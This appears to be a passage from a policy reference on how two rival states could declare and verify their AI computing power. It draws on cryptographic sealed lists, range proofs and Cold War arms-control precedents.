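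Suppose for simplicity that State B has only four sites, with 400,000, 110,000, 80,000 and 60,000 H100-equivalents. It writes an entry for each, adds a random number and hashes the result to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. Then it computes

h₁₂ = Hash(h₁, h₂)

h₃₄ = Hash(h₃, h₄)

root = Hash(h₁₂, h₃₄)

B publishes only the root. To open Site 4, it gives inspectors that entry's text and random number, plus h₃ and h₁₂. The inspectors hash the text and number together to get h₄, combine h₄ with h₃ to get h₃₄, and combine h₃₄ with h₁₂ to compute a root. If this matches the published root, the entry was on the original list. If B had changed 60,000 to 90,000, the roots would not match. The inspectors learn nothing about the other three sites, because h₃ and h₁₂ are just codes.

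### A leaf for every square of the map

In the full design, the state lays a grid over its map and assigns a leaf to every grid point. A point with no site gets a sealed entry for "nothing here". Each point's coordinates, written in binary, give the route from the root to its leaf, with each digit meaning left or right.

Philippe and colleagues worked out this scheme for North Korea. Earlier American plans had asked the country to declare all its nuclear sites and weapons near the start of a disarmament process, which Pyongyang would have seen as handing over a target list. A grid spaced at one minute of latitude and longitude has 7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points, each covering roughly 1.9 by 1.4 kilometres. They expected only 100 to 200 sites, so nearly all the leaves would be empty. To open a leaf, North Korea would reveal the leaf's text and 18 codes. The root fits on a slip of paper, so North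 Korea's diplomats could bring it to the first meeting.

The method should scale easily to a larger country. A grid with a hundred times as many points would have about 15 million leaves, and opening one leaf would take 24 codes instead of 18.

Each entry can also have several levels. In the North Korean example, the outer level contains the facility's type, coordinates and status, along with the hash of an inner message. The inner message gives the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. The state can open the outer level early and keep the inner one sealed until just before an inspection. The outer level also contains a random number supplied by the other side, which proves that the state didn't write the entry before that number existed.

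For a data centre, the outer level might give the address, the next the capacity and chip types, and the innermost the serial numbers and network links. This order is awkward for a state that would rather reveal its capacity than its addresses. Reversing the levels wouldn't help, because the route to a leaf gives the site's location. Such a state would need a separate sealed list not tied to the map.

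Escrow also works better for a nuclear freeze than for a chip build-up. North Korea would promise not to move weapons between sites, so its sealed inventory would stay correct, but State B's would be out of date within months because it keeps adding chips. Philippe and colleagues suggest that a state sign a new commitment each period and include the hash of the previous one, so that it can't later swap out an old list. With quarterly lists, State B would build up a sealed history of its growth.

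*Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) presents the value of a history of commitments as a reason for states to start making them before they are ready to disclose anything. Years later, a state could open old entries to show where a particular warhead had been. It could do the same for chips with serial numbers. A government seems to have little to lose by starting now, since publishing a root hash reveals nothing and doesn't bind it to any limits.

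### How inspections build confidence in the sealed entries

Suppose State A's analysts are 80% confident that B's 20 entries are all true, and think that otherwise two are false. Each clean inspection should make them more confident about the entries they haven't seen. The National Academies chapter gives a formula for this:

new confidence = c / [1 − P(1 − c)]

Here c is the confidence before the inspections, and P is the chance that the inspections would have found cheating if there was any. If the visits are random, P is calculated from the same sampling odds as for an open list. If B picks the sites, it can leave the two false entries until last, so P is zero for the first 18 visits.

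| Clean inspections | A's confidence if inspectors draw at random | A's confidence if B picks the sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 88% | 80% |
| 10 | 94% | 80% |
| 15 | 99% | 80% |

Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea might insist on choosing the order, beginning with sites that are less sensitive or already known to foreigners. As a compromise, B could pick the first five sites and inspectors could draw the next five at random from the other 15. Ten clean visits would then bring A's confidence to 90%, a little below the 94% from ten random visits, and B would have some time to see how the inspectors behaved before risking its more sensitive sites.

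If inspectors picked grid points at random from a map-based tree of North Korea, they would hit a declared site only about once in 750 to 1,500 tries. They would need to draw instead from a numbered list of sealed entries, like the one in the 2005 proposal, with each entry matching a leaf of the tree. B would then have to reveal how many sites it has or pad the list with dummies, in which case inspectors would waste some draws on the dummies.

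Staged opening also gives B time to deceive inspectors between visits. B could truck chips from a site that inspectors had already counted to one they hadn't. Philippe and colleagues would have inspectors tag the items they count. For AI chips, inspectors could record serial numbers instead, if B couldn't forge them.

### A challenge about one location

Random visits test whether the entries are true, and the map helps check whether the list is complete. If A's analysts see a suspicious building, they give B the coordinates, and B opens that one leaf. If the leaf contains a site, B did declare it, and inspectors can check the details on a later visit. If the leaf is empty, B has to let inspectors in to show that the building is harmless.

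B cannot avoid this by adding the site to its list after it is asked, because that would change the root. Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk of exposure gives a state a reason to seal a complete list from the start. The map improves on a plain list of codes, because with a plain list B would have to open every entry to prove that a building was not on it.

However, a challenge helps only with places that somebody already suspects. Nobody will probably ever challenge a data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents that looks like a supermarket from above. A hidden building might also share a grid point with a declared site, so each entry should list every data centre within its square.

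A could also use challenges to reconstruct B's list, as it could with a registry. B replies to A directly, so every correct guess confirms an address, whereas an inspectorate could tell A only about violations. The simplest protection is a small yearly quota of challenges, which would force A to save them for buildings it seriously suspects.

### What the seal cannot do

A root prevents later changes to a list but doesn't show that the list is true. If B seals 18 true entries and two false ones, the root fixes the false entries along with the true ones. The National Academies chapter compares a sealed declaration to a sealed bid in an auction, except that the envelope opens only with the bidder's cooperation. B might refuse to open its list because it has lied, or because relations have soured and it fears an attack.

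Once B has opened an entry, it can't seal it again. If talks collapse after B has opened five entries, A keeps those five addresses, but the other 15 stay secret. B is still much better off than in a direct exchange, where it would have revealed all 20 on the first day.

The seal also depends on the hash function. The 2005 study used SHA-1 as its example and described producing two messages with the same code as infeasible. Researchers later produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 code. A state with the same ability could prepare two site lists with the same root, then open whichever list suited it. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining two hash functions, one chosen by each side, so that the seal holds as long as either function does. If doubts arose about that combination, the state could reseal its old lists with a stronger one.

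### Proving a total without opening the list

With a sealed list, inspectors can check sites one at a time, but they still can't tell whether the entries add up to the total that the state has declared. Hashes are no help here, because the hash of a sum has no useful relation to the hashes of its parts. Other commitments do allow addition. In the best-known kind, the Pedersen commitment, a state seals a number x with a random number r by computing

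C = gˣ × hʳ

The values g and h are public, and the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime. Nobody can work out x from C. If B seals its four capacities this way, anyone can multiply the four commitments together:

C₁ × C₂ × C₃ × C₄ = g^(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) × h^(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄)

B then announces the total, 650,000, and the sum of its four random numbers. If these give the same product, the sealed capacities add up to 650,000, and B has not revealed any of them. The two sides have to choose g and h together, because a state that secretly knew how g and h were related could open its commitments to any total.

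B could cheat by adding a fake fifth entry of minus 200,000 and proving that its total was 450,000. To rule this out, B needs a range proof, which shows that a sealed number lies between two limits without revealing the number. In a simple version, B writes the number in binary and seals each digit separately. B then proves that every digit is 0 or 1, without showing which, and that the digits combine to give the original number. Twenty-one binary digits can represent whole numbers from 0 to about 2.1 million, which is enough for any data centre today and excludes negative numbers.

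The same tool can prove that a total lies within a band. If B's full list of 20 sites adds up to a sealed total X, B can prove that X is between 1 million and 4 million by showing that X − 1 million and 4 million − X are both at least zero. State A could use the tool to prove that its total was below a cap of 13 million without declaring that it was 12 million.

This would fix a weakness of bare totals and bands, because inspectors could open a few random entries and visit those sites, knowing that the declared figure was calculated from the same list. If B left a site off the list, the total would omit it too, so A would still have to compare the total with chip sales.

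It is unclear whether anyone has worked out such a scheme for compute declarations. Philippe and colleagues use only hashes, and Glaser and Philippe would confirm a limit on warheads by opening selected entries and inspecting those sites. Baker and colleagues want states to use technologies that keep data confidential when reporting how they use AI chips. Their purpose, however, is to check which models, data and code the chips ran. The cryptography is standard, but persuading two governments to trust the software might be harder, since each would suspect that the other's experts had found a flaw its own had missed.

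An exact total would also bring back the subtraction problem. As inspections went on, A could subtract what the opened sites held from the total and learn what the sealed sites held, without the errors in outside estimates. If B had instead proved only that its total was between 1 and 4 million, and had opened 15 sites holding 1.3 million, the five sealed sites could hold anything up to 2.7 million.

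## In what order to release data, and what to do when figures conflict

Two states could declare their AI computing power in steps, starting with rough figures and working towards a full site list, in the hope that each step makes the next easier to accept. American and Soviet negotiators seem to have done something like this. In 1972 Moscow supplied almost no data about its missiles, and by 1991 it was listing them base by base. But it's less clear that the early steps caused the later ones.

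### From American estimates to Soviet coordinates

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in May 1972 with a temporary freeze on missile launchers, although the Soviet Union supplied no database of its forces. An American plan for a similar freeze had failed in 1964, partly because it needed inspections that neither side really wanted. Coe and Vaynman explain that by the time of SALT I, each side could use satellites to count silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers instead.

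The submarine figures show how little Moscow had to reveal. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations*, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, explains to a Soviet deputy minister how he reached a ceiling of 62 boats. He started with the 41 to 43 modern submarines "which we think you have", added older boats to reach 48, and then added submarines that would replace old land-based missiles. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, later gave him a paper that also listed 62 boats. Kissinger had already given his figures to the Soviet ambassador, so the paper may have just repeated an American estimate.

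SALT II, which the two countries signed in June 1979, included an agreed data base. The text, reproduced by FAS (1979), gives each side's totals in ten categories and no locations. For 1 November 1978, the main figures were:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Launchers for submarine missiles | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
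| Total | 2,284 | 2,504 |

Even these totals showed some modernisation. By the day of signing, the Soviet Union still had the same number of missile launchers, but 48 more of them were equipped for missiles with several warheads. A compute declaration could show upgrades in the same way if it broke down the total by chip generation.

The parties promised to update the data when SALT II entered into force, which it never did. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and President Carter stopped seeking ratification. Nazarkin (2021) describes the early 1980s as one of the worst periods of the Cold War. Both governments said they would observe the treaty anyway, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, but in 1986 President Reagan declared that the Soviet Union had not done so.

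The next agreement, the 1987 INF Treaty, went much further. It banned land-based intermediate-range missiles, and its data annex listed the missiles and launchers at each site, with public coordinates. Inspectors checked the initial figures, watched the missiles being destroyed, confirmed that sites had closed, made short-notice visits and monitored one factory on each side.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed in November 1990, required even more detail. Each state told the others how many tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and attack helicopters each of its units held, and where. Because the treaty limited equipment rather than troops, it avoided the argument that had troubled the Vienna talks over who counted as a soldier.

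START I followed in July 1991, with base-by-base data on long-range missiles and bombers. Its convenient counting rule treated each existing type of missile as carrying a fixed number of warheads, set out in the data memorandum, according to the treaty text published by Equipo Nizkor, a human-rights group. A compute agreement could similarly assign a fixed number of H100-equivalents to each model of server rack.

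| Agreement | Data declared | Who received them | What had changed politically |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | No Soviet data base | Nobody | Relations were improving |
| SALT II, 1979 | National totals | Each other and the public | Détente had lasted for years but was fading |
| INF, 1987 | Missiles and launchers at each site | Each other and the public | Soviet leaders had come to value secrecy less |
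| Conventional forces, 1990 | Equipment of each unit, with its location | All 22 signatories | Communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe |
| START I, 1991 | Missiles, launchers and bombers at each base | Each other, and the public without exact coordinates | The Cold War was ending |

### Did the totals lead to the inspections?

The early totals do not appear to have created a habit of openness. Such a habit should have brought gradually finer data in the 1980s, but there was an eight-year gap and then a jump to published coordinates. The INF data didn't refine the SALT II totals either, since the two treaties covered different missiles.

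Better relations don't fully explain the jump. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, cite the INF Treaty as an agreement that rivals negotiated while relations were tense. They attribute part of the change to a new Soviet view of how much secrecy the country needed.

Coe and Vaynman describe an August 1986 Politburo meeting where this view prevailed. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, head of the General Staff, objected that inspectors in Europe would find weak and disorganised Soviet divisions and "see all that shame". The political leaders overruled him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that the opposition to inspections was basically an effort to hide weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman take him to mean weaknesses that threatened some leaders' careers more than the country's defence.

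The United States had proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but backed away when it realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories. By April 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev was offering more intrusive checks than Washington would accept.

SALT II probably helped START I modestly, because its negotiators had already argued about what counted as a launcher or a heavy bomber. That is a good reason to start with definitions and totals. But these cases mostly involve the same two powers over less than 20 years, during which one of them changed its whole foreign policy, so they can't show that a state which declares a total will later declare its sites.

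States can also become less open. The first public figures under New START were less detailed than those under START I. When the United States released its own detailed figures in late 2011, Kristensen (2011) wrote that the pressure was now "squarely on Russia" to do the same, but Russia never did. Each step in a compute agreement should therefore be useful even if the next one never happens.

### Going first without a treaty

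A state can begin before its rival agrees to anything. Patton and Podvig call this demonstrative verification in *Verification Without a Treaty* (2025), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The state makes a clear public commitment, publishes the procedure it will use to prove compliance, and relies on evidence that outsiders can check for themselves, such as commercial satellite images.

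In the main example, a state promises to keep missiles in no more than 100 of its 300 silos. It publishes the locations of all 300, along with a sealed list of the 200 that are empty. Every six months, a public source of random numbers picks two entries from the sealed list, and then one of those two silos for a demonstration the next day. The state opens the silo for satellites to photograph, or broadcasts the opening live. The suggested sources of random numbers are a Chilean service that draws on earthquake signals and Santiago's public transport, or the EuroMillions lottery.

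Suppose the state has really loaded 150 silos, so 50 of the 200 entries marked "empty" are false. Each demonstration has a 25% chance of picking one of them, and four demonstrations over two years have a 68% chance of picking at least one. Unloading missiles takes hours, and Patton and Podvig think a state couldn't secretly empty and refill so many silos every six months.

The state could cheat more easily by listing 150 silos that really are empty and entering 50 of them twice, so that every demonstration succeeds. Patton and Podvig propose opening two entries each time to guard against this, but admit that the chance of finding a duplicate is small. In this example it is 0.25% per draw, or about once in 200 years. A sealed list of data centres would need better protection, because duplicates of honest entries would also make a false entry less likely to be drawn. The map-based list described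 earlier, with one leaf for each location, provides that protection if inspectors can require the state to show that no two numbered entries lead to the same leaf.

The method is harder to apply to compute, because satellites can see inside an open silo but not inside a server. State B could film a tour of a randomly chosen data centre and confirm its location by painting a pattern outside that satellites would later see, but viewers still couldn't tell whether the racks held the declared chips. The method might work better for chips in storage. Patton and Podvig suggest placing barriers or shipping containers in front of nuclear storage bunkers and using radar satellites to check that nobody has moved them. The same could work for a warehouse of unused chips, although they propose experiments to find out how small a movement the satellites could detect.

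Unilateral promises are also easier to believe from some states than from others. In 1991 and 1992, the United States and Russia each promised to remove nuclear weapons from surface ships, with no inspections. Patton and Podvig are certain that the United States did so, because its military planning and purchasing are open, but they are less confident about Russia. A state whose chip buyers publish audited accounts would similarly be easier to believe.

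### A possible sequence for compute

Governments have worried about the order of disclosure since the start of the Cold War. A 1951 CIA estimate quoted by Coe and Vaynman called for limits on inspection, partly to prevent "premature disclosure in an earlier phase of information reserved for a later phase". A 1959 Soviet proposal would have allowed more inspection as disarmament advanced.

For AI, Harack and colleagues recommend gradual implementation because states fear sudden shifts in power. They describe several tools for this but say they do not address the difficult question of how to design the phases. The six steps below, including their order and the conditions for moving on, are original to this reference, but the sealed list comes from Philippe and colleagues and the public random draw from Patton and Podvig.

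| Step | What the rival learns | What it can verify | What should be in place before the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared definition | Nothing about actual holdings | That both sides get the same answer from the same inventory | A conversion table, a counting date and rules for stored and rented chips |
| 2. Test exchange at three known sites | Chip types and capacity at those sites | The count at those sites | A tested inspection procedure and an explanation for each mismatch |
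| 3. National bands | The rough size of the stock | Only large falsehoods, using sales data and known sites | Two reports on time and a private channel for questions |
| 4. Sealed site list | At most, the number of entries | That nobody has changed the list since | A method for random draws, trained inspectors and limits on exemptions |
| 5. Random openings | A few addresses and capacities each round | Whether those entries are true | Several clean rounds with no leaks |
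| 6. Full confidential list | Every site if the list goes to the rival, little if it goes to an inspectorate | Any entry, and omissions with the help of intelligence | |

As a first step, negotiators could give both governments the same ten invented inventories, including awkward items such as H20s, consumer cards and chips still in boxes, and compare the totals. In the Vienna talks, the two sides argued for years before exchanging breakdowns that suggested they might be counting different people. Keeping the exercise private would help. The SALT delegations agreed in 1969 to keep their talks private so that they could speak frankly, according to Russian Life (2007).

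In the second step, each state would pick sites whose addresses are already public. Suppose State B offers its largest site, which has 400,000 H100-equivalents. If every rack holds 72 chips worth 2.5 H100-equivalents each, the site would have about 2,200 racks. Inspectors could count them all and open 100 at random. If 5% of the racks held faster chips than declared, inspectors would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of those racks. START I offers a precedent for such a rehearsal. In a side agreement reproduced by FAS, the parties arranged to exhibit weapons, and to hold inspections during those exhibitions, before inspections of the baseline data began.

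National bands come third because they commit each government to an official figure while revealing little. If B couldn't produce even a band on time, A would learn that B was either unwilling to continue or unable to count its own chips. Inability is quite possible. According to a discussion held by the National Security Archive, the Soviet side's lack of transparency came partly from a divide between what the Foreign Ministry and the General Staff knew about military doctrine.

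A state could seal its site list much earlier than step four, since the list only has to exist before the openings begin.

In step five, inspectors would open a few entries each round, perhaps three drawn at random and two they choose themselves. Harack and colleagues suggest shortening the delay between sealing and opening as the agreement matures. The first round might open entries from a year-old list, the second from a nine-month-old list, and so on until the fifth round used the current list. Harack and colleagues warn that a long delay may postpone the discovery of a lie in the sealed record.

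They would let states exempt a few sites at first and tighten the limit later. When the states are unequal, it matters whether the limit is a percentage or a fixed number. If each could exempt 5% of its declared total, B could withhold 75,000 H100-equivalents and A could withhold 600,000, which is 40% of B's total. A fixed limit of 75,000 would cover one average site in B but not in A, where the average site is almost three times that size. A's negotiators would presumably prefer the percentage and B's the fixed number. A rival also learns something from each exemption, such as how much of a state's compute may be military.

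For the last step, the states must choose who receives the data. In one option from Harack and colleagues' plan, a third party carries out the first inspections and the two states gradually take over. If no suitable body exists yet, the states could begin by inspecting each other and hand the work to a third party later. Starting with a third party seems safer for State B, because State A would see B's sites only after the arrangement had worked for some time.

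With six-month rounds, the six steps could easily take three and a half years, which is a serious difficulty. At the recent growth rate of China's official total, B's stock would grow to 23 times its size in that time, and the sites in the test exchange would be a small part of it. If the states agreed definitions, ran the test and sealed their first lists all in the same six months, they might finish in 18 months, when the stock would be about four times its original size. The Cold War precedent, which took 19 years, is a poor guide to the right pace here.

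### If one side stops at totals

State B might declare a band, get what it wanted in return, and then refuse to seal a list. Early signs would include late reports, new objections to definitions it had already accepted, and repeated requests to postpone the random draw.

State A could attach a benefit to every step, so that B loses something by stopping. For example, A could approve more chip exports after each clean round of openings. A should also not grant the benefit for the full list until B has released it. This approach is more promising than publishing more of A's own data to shame B into following, which the New START experience suggests wouldn't work.

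SALT II tied its data update to the treaty's entry into force, so when ratification failed, the update never came. Negotiators of a compute agreement could prevent this by setting calendar dates for the reports, starting at signature.

If B still won't release more detail, A should keep the coarse reports and compare them with chip sales, as long as the agreement doesn't depend on finer data. If A had already accepted a cap that only a site list could verify, it couldn't check B's compliance.

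### Ninety grams of plutonium

In May 1992, North Korea gave the International Atomic Energy Agency its first declaration of nuclear material. It said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods, on one occasion in 1990. That is about 1% of the 8 kilograms the agency considers enough for a bomb.

Inspectors took samples from the equipment and the waste. Their analysis showed that North Korea had separated plutonium on at least three occasions, in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and that the waste did not match the plutonium the country had presented. They could show that the declaration was false without finding any hidden plutonium, but they couldn't tell from the samples whether the missing amount was a few more grams or enough for a weapon.

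To find out, the agency wanted to examine two suspected waste sites. North Korea said they were military facilities and refused. In March 1993 it responded to the demand for access by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it suspended the withdrawal in June. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium plants but postponed the question of past production. The agreement broke down in late 2002 and early 2003, before inspectors could settle that question.

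North Korea's declaration was small, but it was specific enough to test. If it had given only a range of zero to 10 kilograms, the samples might not have contradicted it. Installation dates could make declarations of compute testable in a similar way. If State B says the first chips at a site began work in March, but the electricity meter shows a steady 80 megawatts from the previous October, inspectors know something is wrong. Like the plutonium samples, the meter wouldn't show where any missing chips had gone.

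### When a declaration conflicts with intelligence

Most conflicts will start with weaker evidence. Suppose State B declares 1 to 4 million H100-equivalents, and State A's analysts estimate 4.8 million from chip sales. If that estimate is as uncertain as ChinaTalk's estimate for China, the true figure could be as low as 3.1 million, so B may well be telling the truth. The analysts' whole range would lie above B's only if their central estimate exceeded about 6.2 million. Finding one unlisted building could be stronger evidence that B's declaration is wrong than a large gap between the two totals.

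Conflicting figures are a warning sign when the gap between them grows from one report to the next, or remains after both sides have corrected for definitions and delivery dates. A should begin by asking B about the gap privately and setting a deadline for the answer. If the answer doesn't explain the gap, B could break its total down by chip model, then open the sealed entry for a disputed location, and finally admit inspectors. The parties need to agree on this order beforehand, including what happens if B refuses the last request. In the North Korean case, the agency could prove a mismatch but couldn't make the country admit inspectors.

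More detail can make a dispute easier to settle. Just before signing the conventional forces treaty, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, outside the area the treaty covered. Its first declaration also left out the equipment of three army divisions that it had reassigned to coastal defence. Western governments objected, and the United States delayed ratification. Because the argument concerned particular units, the two sides could negotiate about them directly. In June 1991, seven months after signing, Moscow agreed to count the equipment towards its limits and to destroy or convert thousands of the weapons it had moved. In the earlier Vienna talks, by contrast, the two alliances had failed for years to explain a difference of 150,000 troops between their figures. But Moscow also wanted an agreement much more in 1991 than it had during those talks, so the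 finer data wasn't the only reason the dispute was settled.

As with the weapons moved behind the Urals, a state that knows the counting date for the first compute declaration could ship chips to a friendly country beforehand. Negotiators could ask for a record of large transfers during the previous year.

A violation doesn't have to end the agreement. Egel and Vaynman point out that the Soviet Union broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, and that the two powers still negotiated the INF Treaty while that dispute was unresolved. They recommend giving states penalties they can impose within an agreement, so that withdrawal isn't the only serious response. In a compute agreement, state A could suspend chip exports until state B corrected its list.

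### When the proof would expose a source

If A's evidence comes from an engineer inside one of B's laboratories, making its case could expose the engineer. This is the disclosure dilemma that Carnegie and Carson describe. Before making an accusation, officials should check for this problem by asking whether their case would fail without one person or one intercepted message.

Something like this happened to the INF Treaty. The United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile in 2014 but didn't name the missile until 2017. Russia denied the violation and put what it said was the missile on display in January 2019. American officials stayed away, and the treaty ended that August. Patton and Podvig note that a state that stages such a display controls what visitors see, so its rival can always dispute the result. They also say disputes are harder to resolve when the accuser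 won't disclose the basis for its claim.

A's best option is usually to establish the same fact from another source. Once its analysts know which building to examine, they can buy commercial images of it or look for permits and electricity records. A could also give the secret evidence to an inspectorate. The United States did this with its photographs of North Korea, but North Korea then objected that the inspectorate was relying on a hostile state's intelligence.

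The two visits that inspectors choose for themselves in each round could also help, but only if inspectors regularly pick some sites on a hunch, without secret evidence. B then can't tell when a choice rests on a secret source.

Evidence from the agreement's own inspections avoids the problem, because B already knows how A got it. Egel and Vaynman make this argument about the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights. Information from those flights helped Washington respond to Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014, and Washington could share such information without revealing its own sources.

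### If talks collapse after locations are known

The signs that an agreement is about to collapse are often procedural. About six months before Russia suspended New START, it refused to let inspections resume. In a compute agreement, B might cancel a visit, stop answering questions about a disputed site or recall its staff from the inspectorate.

At that point, the states should stop opening sealed entries before arguing about anything else, because neither can take back an address it has revealed. B can put new chips at sites whose entries it hasn't opened, or build elsewhere. Inspectors should return or destroy detailed floor plans if the agreement requires it, but B can't safely assume that A kept no copy. This is another reason to put the most sensitive details in the innermost level of each sealed entry.

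A pause in openings need not stop the coarser reports. After Russia suspended the conventional forces treaty in 2007, the United States and its allies kept sending Russia their data for about four years, though they received none in return. But the treaty still had many other members, and two rivals with no other parties to consider would probably stop sooner.

Either state could also continue alone by publishing a new sealed list every quarter and reporting its national band under the agreed definitions. Patton and Podvig suggest something similar for New START, arguing that if either country published its totals again, it would be fairly strong evidence that the country meant to stay within the limits. A sealed list would be weaker evidence while it stayed closed. But if talks resumed two years later, inspectors could open old entries and check them against satellite images and purchase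 records from the period without visits.
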